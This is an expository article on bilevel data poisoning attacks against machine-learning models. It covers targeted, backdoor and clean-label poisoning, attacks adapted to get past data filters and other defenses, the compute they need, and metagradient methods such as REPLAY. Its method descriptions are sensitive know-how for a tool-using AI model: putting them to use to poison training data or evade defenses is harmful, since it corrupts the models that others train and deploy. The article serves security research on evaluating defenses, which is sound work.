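# The computational cost of bilevel adaptive poisoning attacks, and the approximations used in their place

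## What is a bilevel poisoning attack, and what makes it adaptive?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that a model someone else trains on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Large training sets are vulnerable because they often come from strangers, as when photos are scraped from the web or chatbots learn from users' messages. A *bilevel* poisoning attack searches for the most harmful examples by solving one optimization problem inside another. The attacker adjusts the poison in the outer problem and judges each adjustment by its effect on the model trained in the inner problem. The attack is *adaptive* if the attacker knows the victim's defense and optimizes the poison against it.

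### Training, and who controls what

A neural network turns an input, say a photo, into an answer by way of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Call the list $\theta$. Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers disagree with the labels on the training examples. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

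$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, and training passes through the whole dataset many times. An example can influence the model only through the gradients it contributes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats the entire procedure as a function that takes the training setup, including the data, and returns a trained model. This view is useful for describing poisoning. The attacker controls a small part of the dataset $D$ and wants $\mathcal{A}(D)$, the weights that training on $D$ returns, to have a particular flaw.

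*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photo of a parrot. The *victim*, the party that trains the model, trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. The attacker wants the classifier to label that one parrot photo "dog". The photo isn't in the training set, and the attacker doesn't change it. Instead, the attacker alters 500 training photos of dogs, too slightly for a person to notice. If the attack works, the classifier labels the parrot a dog, but it still recognizes an eagle and an owl as birds, and its accuracy on ordinary test photos looks normal. To extend the example, suppose the victim uses a filter before training to remove photos that look unlike the rest of their class.

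An attack of this kind, aimed at one or a few chosen inputs, is *targeted*. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from two other kinds. An *indiscriminate* attack tries to raise the model's error on all inputs, which amounts to a denial of service. A *backdoor* attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so that any input carrying the trigger gets the label the attacker wants. The backdoor attacker therefore has to tamper with the training data and later with the input. The parrot attack requires tampering only with the training data, so it remains possible when the attacker can't alter the photo that the deployed system will take.

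The 500 dog photos keep their correct label, "dog", so someone checking the labels by hand would find nothing wrong. This makes the attack *clean-label*. The attacker works within two limits. The *poison budget* is the number or share of training examples the attacker may add or change, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The *perturbation bound* is the largest change allowed to each of them. Huang and colleagues let every pixel value move by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, along with a small shift in colour. Budgets vary widely between papers. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked a network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection by changing 0.1% of its images within the same 8 levels. Some indiscriminate attacks alter a large part of the dataset, though Cinà and colleagues doubt that many real attackers could do this.

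Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals, with gray-box attackers in between. Geiping and colleagues consider a gray-box attacker who knows the victim's network architecture but not the random initial weights, the order of the batches or the random crops and flips that the victim applies to the photos. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, grant the attacker full knowledge of the training algorithm and the clean data. They admit that this may look generous, but answer that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. Their assumption makes most sense for an *evaluator*,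 a researcher who attacks a defense to find out how good it is and therefore wants to test the worst case.

Huang and colleagues score the parrot attack by training a fresh network on the poisoned data and checking how it labels the parrot. The attack succeeds only if the label is "dog", so another wrong label, such as "cat", counts as a failure. The *attack success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. For an indiscriminate attack, the natural measure is the loss of accuracy. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a success rate averaged over randomly drawn targets mixes photos that are easy to poison with photos that are hard, and they argue for judging attacks on the hard ones.

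### The nested problem

The attacker needs to optimize because of the limits on what it can add to the training set. Without them, as Geiping and colleagues note, it could simply insert the parrot photo with the label "dog", and the victim's model would learn that label in training. Instead, the attacker has to get the same effect by making small changes to 500 photos that still look like dogs, and it can't tell which changes will work just by looking.

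Let $D$ be the untouched photos, $P$ the poisoned ones, and $\mathcal{C}$ the collection of all poison sets that respect the budget and the perturbation bound. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the network calls the parrot $x_t$ a dog. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, \text{dog};\, \theta(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(P) = \mathcal{A}(D \cup P)$$

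The attacker looks for the way of altering these 500 dog photos, by no more than 8 levels per pixel, that makes a network trained on them and the other 49,500 photos most likely to classify the parrot as a dog. The minimization on the left is the attacker's problem, called the *outer problem*. The *inner problem*, on the right, is the training done by the victim, who is only trying to fit the training data and doesn't know about the parrot.

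*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the solution as a loop. The attacker trains the model on the current poison until training converges, uses the trained model to improve the poison, and repeats both steps until the attacker's loss stops improving. The attack takes so much computation because each pass through the loop includes a whole training run.

Most papers write the right-hand side a little differently, as $\theta(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta)$, meaning that training finds weights with the lowest possible training loss. This was reasonable for the simple classifiers of the early literature. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) recounts that those attacks relied on an exact solution of the inner problem. It is an idealization for a deep network, because many different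 weights fit the training data about equally well, and which ones training finds depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches (together, the *seed*). An attacker who can't know the victim's seed wants poison that works on average over seeds. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect solution for one network is less useful to the attacker than one that carries over to newly initialized networks.

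A different goal changes only the outer objective. An indiscriminate attacker maximizes the loss on clean held-out data. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), a paper on faster methods for bilevel problems in general, still uses this version as one of its tests. A backdoor attacker minimizes the loss on inputs with the trigger, usually while keeping the loss on clean inputs low to avoid suspicion. Goldblum and colleagues treat the other families of poisoning methods as heuristics for this bilevel problem. On that view, a method that needs less computation is good to the extent that its answer comes close to the bilevel problem's solution.

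### Putting the defense inside

So far the victim has trained on whatever arrived. Now bring back the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write such a defense out in steps, the simplest of which goes as follows. The victim computes the average of each class, measures how far each example lies from its class average, discards the farthest examples (5% of each class in their experiments) and trains on what remains. In symbols, the filter has parameters $\beta$, here the class averages, which a fitting procedure $B$ computes from all the data, and it keeps the examples in a set $\mathcal{F}_\beta$. The inner problem becomes

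$$\theta(P) = \mathcal{A}\big((D \cup P) \cap \mathcal{F}_{\beta}\big), \qquad \beta = B(D \cup P)$$

The poison $P$ now appears twice, in the data the network trains on, as before, and in the data that sets the filter's cutoff. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 dog photos, so a 5% rule always discards 250 of them. If the poisoned photos are close enough to the average, the 250 discarded photos are all clean, and they may show unusual dogs that would have taught the network something useful. Koh and colleagues mention that an attacker might aim for this, though their own attacks don't.

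In the parrot example, poison can barely shift a filter that compares raw pixels. The poison makes up a tenth of the dog class and changes each pixel by at most 8 levels, so each pixel of the average dog image moves by at most 0.8 of a level (ignoring the colour shift). This limit doesn't apply to a filter that compares the internal features of a neural network, because, as Cinà and colleagues note, small changes to an image can cause large changes in its features. The effect can also be much larger when the attacker has a bigger budget and can place points freely. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. With a filter built on the true class averages, which poison cannot change, they calculated that even 30% poison could raise the error to at most about 7%. When the filter had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison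 raised the error to 40%. The second filter still worked against 5% poison or less.

Like filters, defenses that change the training procedure can respond to poison. For example, some victims cap how much any single example can move the weights and add random noise. Whether the cap takes effect depends on the gradients that the poisoned examples produce, which the attacker can influence. Let $\mathcal{T}$ stand for the *defended pipeline*, the whole procedure from raw data to trained model, including any filtering, random alteration of images or modified training. The constraint is then $\theta(P) = \mathcal{T}(D \cup P)$. The inner problem may now contain keep-or-discard decisions, which give a gradient-based attacker little useful gradient information.

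### Static and adaptive attacks

An evaluator can test a defense with a static or an adaptive attack. In a *static* attack, the evaluator makes the poison for an undefended model by solving the bilevel problem with $\mathcal{A}$, then feeds it to the defended pipeline $\mathcal{T}$. In an *adaptive* attack, the evaluator solves the problem with $\mathcal{T}$ from the start. (Zhao and colleagues use "static" for any poison that stays fixed once training begins, which would cover both.) In the parrot example, the static attacker finds 500 alterations that work well on an unfiltered network. Perhaps 200 of them stand out from other dogs, so the filter removes them, and the remaining 300 are too few. The adaptive attacker knows about the filter and looks for 500 alterations that stay near the average dog and still make the network label the parrot a dog.

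If both attackers could solve their problems exactly, the adaptive attack would never do worse against the defense, since the adaptive attacker could always choose the static poison. In experiments, Koh and colleagues found that adapting made a large difference. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the five filters in their study, but attacks designed with the filters in mind raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, with only 3% poison. Part of their method was to place poisoned points close to one another, so that a filter that looks for points far from their neighbours would pass them. More recently, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, accounted for detectability when designing attacks on models that predict numbers rather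 than classes, and also got past the leading defenses.

For filters based on class averages, Koh and colleagues could fit the filter once on clean data, hold it fixed and optimize the poison to pass it. Refitting the filter as the poison changed made the attack only slightly stronger. This helps evaluators with limited compute, but the result depends on class averages that barely move under 3% poison, and the models were linear classifiers, which are far simpler than deep networks. The result does not justify holding the filter fixed when a defense reacts strongly to the poison.

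So attacks can be adaptive to different degrees, and the label alone guarantees little. The usual definition, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), is an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the agreed threat model. That paper concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model rather than its training data. Evasion takes far less computation to study, because testing an attack doesn't require retraining the model. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses whose creators had attempted adaptive evaluations. Knowing how a defense worked was not enough to break it, because each attack also had to be carefully tuned to that defense.

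A successful attack shows that the defense has a hole, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the space of possible poison is practically endless and the attack has searched only a small part of it. Steinhardt and colleagues avoided this problem for their simple classifiers by calculating an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Without such a bound, an evaluator can only test the defense against particular attacks, and the most faithful of these has to retrain the victim's model, defense included, for every change to the poison. Few people would run that attack if one that needed less computation looked good enough. A defense that survives its evaluation may therefore be robust, or the attack may have used too little computation to find the hole.

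## Why does a faithful attack have to train the victim's model many times?

A poisoned photo can affect how a network classifies the parrot only if the network is trained on it. Suppose the attacker repaints all 500 dog photos after training has finished. The network still gives the same answer for the parrot, because neither its weights nor the parrot photo has changed.

The chain rule of calculus expresses the same point. To improve a poisoned photo $x_p$, the attacker wants to know how the attacker's loss responds to a small change in it:

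$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{dx_p} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial x_p} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the photo, which is zero here. The second term multiplies how much the trained weights move when the photo changes by how much the parrot's loss moves when the weights change. One trained network is enough to calculate how the loss depends on the weights. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the hard part is $\partial\theta/\partial x_p$, because it depends on everything that happened during training. The derivative on the left, taken through training, is called the *metagradient*, or hypergradient.

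One metagradient isn't enough either, because it describes only small changes to the current poison. After each step, training would produce different weights, and the best direction for the next step may be different too. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), a paper on detecting one type of poison, therefore notes that the attacker has to retrain the model for every candidate poison. Continuing from the previous weights would be faster, but the victim will start from random weights, and a network that has already trained on the old poison may still carry its effects. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reinitialize and retrain their model after every update of the poison.

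A defense gives the attacker another reason to retrain. For example, the filter discards the 250 dog photos farthest from the class average. If the attacker moves one poisoned photo close enough to the average to escape the filter, the filter discards another photo instead, which may be clean or poisoned. Either way, the network trains on a different set, and the attacker has to run the whole pipeline again to find out how this affects the parrot.

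### How the costs multiply

The crudest way to improve the poison would be to change one pixel value, retrain, check whether the parrot's loss has fallen, and go on to the next. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, so 500 photos contain about 1.5 million. The attacker would need that many training runs to find the direction of a single step. A metagradient supplies the whole direction for the price of a few runs. But the attacker still needs many steps, and the other costs multiply this one:

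$$\text{total} = \text{run time} \times \text{runs per metagradient} \times \text{outer steps} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{defense overhead} \times \text{targets}$$

The following example uses illustrative round numbers for a small image classifier, not measurements from an actual attack. A GPU-minute is one minute of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip people usually use to train neural networks.

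| Factor | Assumed value | Running total in GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One training run without the defense | 1 minute | 1 |
| Compute for one metagradient | 8 runs' worth | 8 |
| Outer steps (updates of the poison) | 100 | 800 |
| Seeds averaged at each step | 4 | 3,200 |
| Slowdown caused by the defense | 10 times | 32,000 |
| Targets | 10 | 320,000 |

If training the model without the defense takes one minute, the attack takes a total of 320,000 GPU-minutes, or about 222 GPU-days. If that training took an hour, the same attack would take more than 36 GPU-years.

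Using more processors reduces the running time but not the total amount of computation. The four seeds and ten targets can run in parallel, so an evaluator with 40 processors would finish in about five and a half days. The 100 outer steps must run in order, because each one starts from the poison that the previous step produced.

The product includes the number of seeds because the poison has to work for a victim whose seed is unknown. It includes the number of targets because each target needs its own poison. Poisoned dog photos that make the model label one parrot as a dog may not affect how it labels a truck, and a success rate measured on one target would be weak evidence about the others. A backdoor attacker can often avoid multiplying by the number of targets, since a single poison set is supposed to work on every input that carries the trigger.

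An evaluator can also save compute by reducing these factors. Attacking the undefended model with one seed and one target takes 800 GPU-minutes, or 400 times less. But this produces static poison tuned to one seed, so its failure is weak evidence that the defense works.

### Which defenses raise which cost

A filter based on class averages adds almost no computation, because averages are quick to calculate. Some filters instead examine the features of a network trained on the suspect data. The victim then has to train once to filter the data and again to get the final model, which roughly doubles the computation.

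*Adversarial training* takes much more computation. At every training step, the victim searches for small changes to the photos that raise the current network's loss, then updates the weights on the changed photos. If the search takes ten steps, each with its own gradient, one update requires about eleven gradient computations instead of one. This roughly matches the tenfold slowdown in the example. Each metagradient can also take more computation if the attacker differentiates through the search.

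The computation needed to train an ensemble depends on how the victim divides the data. Suppose the victim splits the training set into 50 separate parts, trains a network on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each network sees a fiftieth of the data, so training all of them for the usual number of passes takes about as much computation as training one ordinary network. If each of the 50 networks instead trains on a random fifth of the data, the total is ten times as high.

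To change an ensemble's prediction, the attacker has to mislead enough of its networks to change the vote, and has to decide where to use a limited number of corrupted examples. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), which studies ensembles trained on random subsets, writes the worst case as an integer program, a problem made up of yes-or-no choices. The attacker chooses which training examples to corrupt, and can change a network's vote only if its training data includes at least one of them. Integer programs are hard to solve in general. This one also doesn't cover what the corrupted examples should look like, and working that out requires retraining.

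Private training, or training with *differential privacy*, caps each example's effect on the weights and adds noise. It can raise two of the factors. To apply the cap, the training program has to handle each example's gradient separately instead of computing one for the whole batch, which usually takes more time or memory. The noise also makes repeated runs on the same data differ more, so the attacker may have to average over more seeds to measure the poison's effect. That effect may also be smaller, since Goldblum and colleagues note that private training offers some resistance to poisoning by limiting what a few altered examples can do. If the overhead and the number of seeds both double, the total computation quadruples.

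### From support vector machines to small neural networks

The first bilevel attacks avoided most of this computation because they targeted simple models. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can find, subject to a penalty for points on the wrong side. Its training loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and the attacker can solve the inner problem exactly.

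The exact solution also gives a formula for how the classifier responds to the poison. Biggio and colleagues sorted the training points into those on the edge of the gap, those that violate it and those safely outside it. As long as no point changes group, the solution changes smoothly as the poisoned point moves, and a small system of linear equations gives the rate of change. The formula stops being valid when a point changes group, so the attack took many tiny steps and solved the training problem again after each one, starting from the previous solution. This update is fast for a support vector machine.

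They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. The attack began with one mislabeled digit and adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show, this single image raised the classifier's error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The image of a 7 gradually came to look more like a 1. Even here, only the inner problem, training the classifier, had an exact solution. The classifier's error has several peaks as the pixels vary, and the attack finds a good one but not necessarily the highest.

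Bilevel attacks can be slow even on linear models. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) timed two of them on small subsets of CIFAR-10, with 300 clean training images and 75 poisoned ones. When the task was to tell frogs from ships, the attack on a support vector machine took 116 seconds and the one on logistic regression, another linear classifier, took 16,851 seconds, or almost five hours. They then tried a heuristic that involves no retraining, which places the poison where examples of one class are most common and gives it the other class's label. This took 7 to 9 seconds and did comparable or greater damage, so the bilevel method isn't always worth the extra computation. But the classifiers were linear and undefended, and the attacker only wanted to raise the overall error. A filter that flags examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbors would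 be a natural defense against this heuristic, and an attacker who wants to get past it has to go back to optimizing.

Neural networks were out of reach for the early methods. Those methods relied on the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at an exact solution, from which the attacker can derive

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_p} = -\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\right)^{-1} \nabla_{x_p}\!\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

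The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss and has one row and one column for every weight. With $p$ weights, storing it takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. For a network with 450,000 weights, which is small by current standards, the matrix has about 200 billion entries and takes up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that methods that avoid forming the matrix still require an accurate solution of the inner problem. People normally stop training a deep network well before reaching such a solution.

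Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the exact solution with a limited number of ordinary training steps, between 60 and 200 in most of their experiments. Their *back-gradient* method computes the metagradient by working backwards through these steps, reconstructing the earlier weights instead of storing them. It still adjusts one poisoned example at a time while holding the others fixed. On a spam dataset, with poison making up 15% of the training data, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%.

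They then tried a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, with more than 450,000 weights. They trained it on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attack added 10 poisoned images, making two passes over them, but the error barely rose. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem to be more resilient, but they limited this conclusion to a simple test with a very small share of poisoned data, and named the lack of a fuller evaluation as their main limitation.

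They were right to be cautious, because the experiment doesn't show whether the network was resilient or the attack was too weak. The attack adjusted ten images one after another, which makes it hard to find images that work well together, and it used a truncated training run, which only approximates a complete one. Three years later, Huang and colleagues optimized all their poisoned images jointly and succeeded against deep networks trained from scratch. Their attack was targeted rather than indiscriminate, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it shows that the earlier failure was no reason to think deep networks were safe from poisoning in general.

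### What NP-hardness does and doesn't imply

In the worst case, a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to find the best poison without all this searching. Bard (1991), in *Some properties of the bilevel programming problem*, proved that bilevel optimization is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to do the same for many other problems for which no such algorithm is known. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, cite Bard for the statement that bilevel optimization is NP-hard even if the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic.

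A bilevel problem can be hard even when both levels are linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) shows that the difficulty remains when the outer player controls a single number. Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024), in *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization*, prove that it can be NP-hard even to get near a *local* optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

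A small example shows how nesting one optimization inside another can trap a player at a poor choice. The outer player picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The inner player responds with the largest $y$ that exceeds neither $x$ nor $1-x$. The outer player's payoff is $x - 1.5y$. As $x$ increases from 0, the payoff falls from 0 to $-0.25$ at $x = 0.5$, then climbs to 1 at $x = 1$. A player who starts at 0, takes small steps and accepts only improvements never leaves, although the best choice is $x = 1$. An attacker who follows metagradients can get stuck on mediocre poison in the same way.

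The difficulty also depends on the inner problem. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, show that bilevel problems built from general polynomials are harder still, one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes (assuming, as most experts do, that the levels differ). Bilevel problems are easier when the inner problem is strongly convex, with a loss shaped like a single bowl, because its solution is then unique and changes smoothly with the outer player's choice. Some simple classifiers have strongly convex training problems, but deep networks don't.

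A particular defended network may still be easy to poison, because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, and the attacker needs only poison that works, not the best possible poison. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an attacker who can only flip training labels. It proves that finding the fewest flips that allow a linear classifier to give one target the desired label is as hard as the classic problem of choosing the fewest points in a graph so that every line touches at least one of them.

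Yet finding some set of flips took them an average of less than two minutes per target on an ordinary eight-core processor. They trained a classifier on the data plus many copies of the target with the desired label, then flipped the labels of the training points that this classifier got wrong. In one case, flipping two labels among more than a thousand training images made a linear classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4. The method was less reliable when they trained new classifiers on the flipped labels. These classifiers gave the target the desired label between 17% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

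Showing that no smaller attack exists was harder. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the proven lower bound on the number of flips averaged less than one, which is almost no guarantee. An evaluator whose attack on a defense fails has the same difficulty showing that no other attack would succeed.

The hardness results don't explain the 222 GPU-days either. That is the compute used by a local search that follows metagradients for 100 steps and isn't guaranteed to find the best poison. The theorems also apply to an idealized inner problem solved to its exact optimum, not to an actual training program. An attacker can differentiate through such a program but has to run it many times, which accounts for most of the compute.

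## What happens when an attacker computes the gradient through all of training?

An attacker who differentiates through all of training finds how each pixel of the poison affects the final model. The idea is old, and Muñoz-González and colleagues applied it to short training runs of small models. The method long failed on complete training runs of deep networks, first because the calculation needed too much memory, and then because the gradients, although correct, were often useless.

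### Working backwards from the trained model

A training program has to remember more than the weights. Many optimizers also keep a running average of recent gradients for each weight, called momentum. Put everything the program carries from one step to the next into a single list, the state $s_t$, and let $z$ stand for all the pixel values of the poisoned photos. One training step is then

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$$

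After $T$ steps the program stops at $s_T$, and the attacker computes the loss $\phi(s_T)$. For a given seed, this loss depends only on $z$.

A small change in $z$ reaches the final loss by many routes. If a poisoned dog photo is in the batch at step 5, it nudges the state $s_6$, and that nudge carries through every later step. The same photo comes up again in the next pass through the data and nudges the state again. The metagradient adds up all these routes. To compute it, the attacker starts at the end with $\lambda_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$, a vector that lists how strongly the loss depends on each number in the final state. Then, for each step from the last to the first, the attacker computes

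$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad g_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{t+1}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ measures how the final loss depends on the state at step $t$, and $g_t$ measures how the poison affects that loss through step $t$ alone. The metagradient is the sum $g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{T-1}$.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and one training example, whose value $z$ the attacker controls. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards $z$, so $\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,z$. The attacker's loss is the weight after two steps. The forward calculation gives $\theta_1 = 0.1z$ and $\theta_2 = 0.19z$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is 0.19. The backward calculation starts with $\lambda_2 = 1$. The second step contributes 0.1 and passes back $\lambda_1 =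 0.9$. The first step contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the sum is again 0.19.

In a real attack, going forwards, the program would have to track how every pixel value affects the state. For the 500 dog photos, this means 1.5 million vectors, each as long as the state. Going backwards takes only one such vector, because the attacker has only one loss.

### Storing some states and recomputing the rest

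The multipliers 0.9 and 0.1 are constant in the one-weight model, but in a neural network they depend on the weights at each step, so the attacker has to revisit every state of the training run in reverse order. A network with 10 million weights takes up 40 MB at four bytes per weight, and momentum doubles this to 80 MB. Saving every state of a 1,000-step run takes 80 GB. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages per weight, so a model with a billion weights needs 12 GB for each state and 12 TB for a thousand states.

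The back-gradient method avoids this by reconstructing the earlier weights, but rounding errors can ruin the reconstruction over a long run. Reversing a step of the one-weight model means dividing by 0.9, which enlarges any error in the weight, so 200 reversed steps enlarge it by a factor of more than a billion. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, list numerical instability among the limits of earlier exact methods.

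REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, instead saves a few states and recomputes the others when they are needed. It arranges the saved states as a tree in which each stretch of training divides into $k$ shorter ones. With $k = 10$ and a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY first trains normally to get the final model, then trains again from the start, saving a state every 100 steps. From the state saved at step 900, it repeats the final 100 steps and saves every tenth state. From step 990, it repeats the final ten steps and saves every state. It then works backwards through those ten steps, deletes their states, and does the same for the ten steps that start at step 980. When it has finished with steps 900 to 1,000, it moves on to the stretch that starts at step 800.

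The program holds at most about 30 states at once, or 2.4 GB. It repeats every step once for each of the tree's three levels, so it runs training four times, including the initial run. In general, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. The table below compares several choices for the same 1,000-step run, not counting the differentiation itself.

| States the program keeps | Number stored | Memory | Training runs |
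|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 80 GB | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 32$ | about 64 | 5.1 GB | 3 |
| REPLAY, $k = 10$ | about 30 | 2.4 GB | 4 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | about 20 | 1.6 GB | 11 |
| Only the first | 1 | 80 MB | about 500 |

With $k = 10$, a run ten times as long needs only ten more stored states and one more repetition, though each repetition is also ten times as long. The method remains practical for long runs because the numbers of stored states and repetitions grow this slowly.

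Differentiating the training steps takes further computation. An ordinary training step includes a backward pass, which computes the gradient used to update the weights. To get $\lambda_t$, the attacker has to differentiate that backward pass too, taking a gradient of a gradient. This requires only the Hessian's product with one vector, not the whole Hessian, and typically takes a few times as much computation as the step itself. If the factor is four, the differentiation adds four runs' worth of computation to the four runs of REPLAY, for a total of eight, the figure used for one metagradient in the 222-GPU-day example.

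*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the compute needed for a metagradient as comparable to that of training. That is fair for a single metagradient, since the compute doesn't depend on how many pixels the attacker controls, but a poisoning attack needs a new one at every outer step. The compute also grows with the number of losses that have to be differentiated separately. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use REPLAY to predict how a model's output on each test example depends on the training data, and they have to go forwards and backwards through training for every test example. An indiscriminate attacker can average the loss over thousands of photos and differentiate the average once, while an attacker with ten separate targets has to repeat the whole calculation for each target.

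The gradient is exact even if training stops well short of a minimum, unlike estimates that rely on inverting the Hessian. But it is exact only for one seed. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the data order so that only the data can change the model. To predict what a newly trained model would do, they suggest averaging over seeds, and a poisoner must do the same.

### When a correct gradient is useless

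A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but an attacker has to change the pixels by a finite amount. Consider the function $f(z) = z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$. Its graph is close to a rising straight line, and raising $z$ by 1 always raises $f$ by about 1. But the graph has tiny ripples, so its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000z)$, swings between $-9$ and $11$. At nearly half of all points, the exact derivative has the wrong sign for choosing a step larger than a ripple.

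Long training runs can produce ripples like these. Each backward step multiplies $\lambda$ by another matrix, and if each multiplication makes it 1% longer, a thousand of them make it about 21,000 times longer. At 10% per step, the result after a thousand steps is too large for the 32-bit numbers that training programs commonly use, and the computer returns infinity. Adam adds another danger because it divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Ilyas and Engstrom use a version with a small constant under the root to prevent this.

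Ilyas and Engstrom explain that training should instead be what they call smooth, meaning that doubling a small increase in a training example's weight should roughly double the resulting change in the model's output. They note that many standard training routines aren't smooth, but that one can often find a similar routine that is.

To find such routines, Engstrom and colleagues needed a test that didn't itself rely on metagradients. They train three models with the same seed, one on the original data $z$, one after moving the data by a small amount $h$ in some direction $v$, and one after moving it by $h$ again. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights from the first model to the second, and $\Delta'$ the change from the second to the third, the score is

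$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_i)$$

The sum covers all weights, and those that moved most count more. A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in the same direction, while a score near 0 means that the first change was almost no help in predicting the second. Engstrom and colleagues call training with a high score *metasmooth*. The score depends on $h$, because ripples much finer than $h$ barely affect it. Computing it takes only three training runs, so Engstrom and colleagues could try many network designs.

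The changes that helped were small. One replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of a group of neighbouring values, with average pooling. With max pooling, a slight change in a photo can make a different value the largest, which makes the gradient jump. Another applied batch normalization, which brings the values inside the network to a standard average and spread for each batch, before the activation function instead of after it. Scaling down the network's final outputs also helped, plausibly because it keeps the predicted probabilities away from the extremes, where the training loss reacts least evenly. These changes make the gradient of a training run informative for changes as large as an attacker wants to make, but they are not themselves an attack or a defense.

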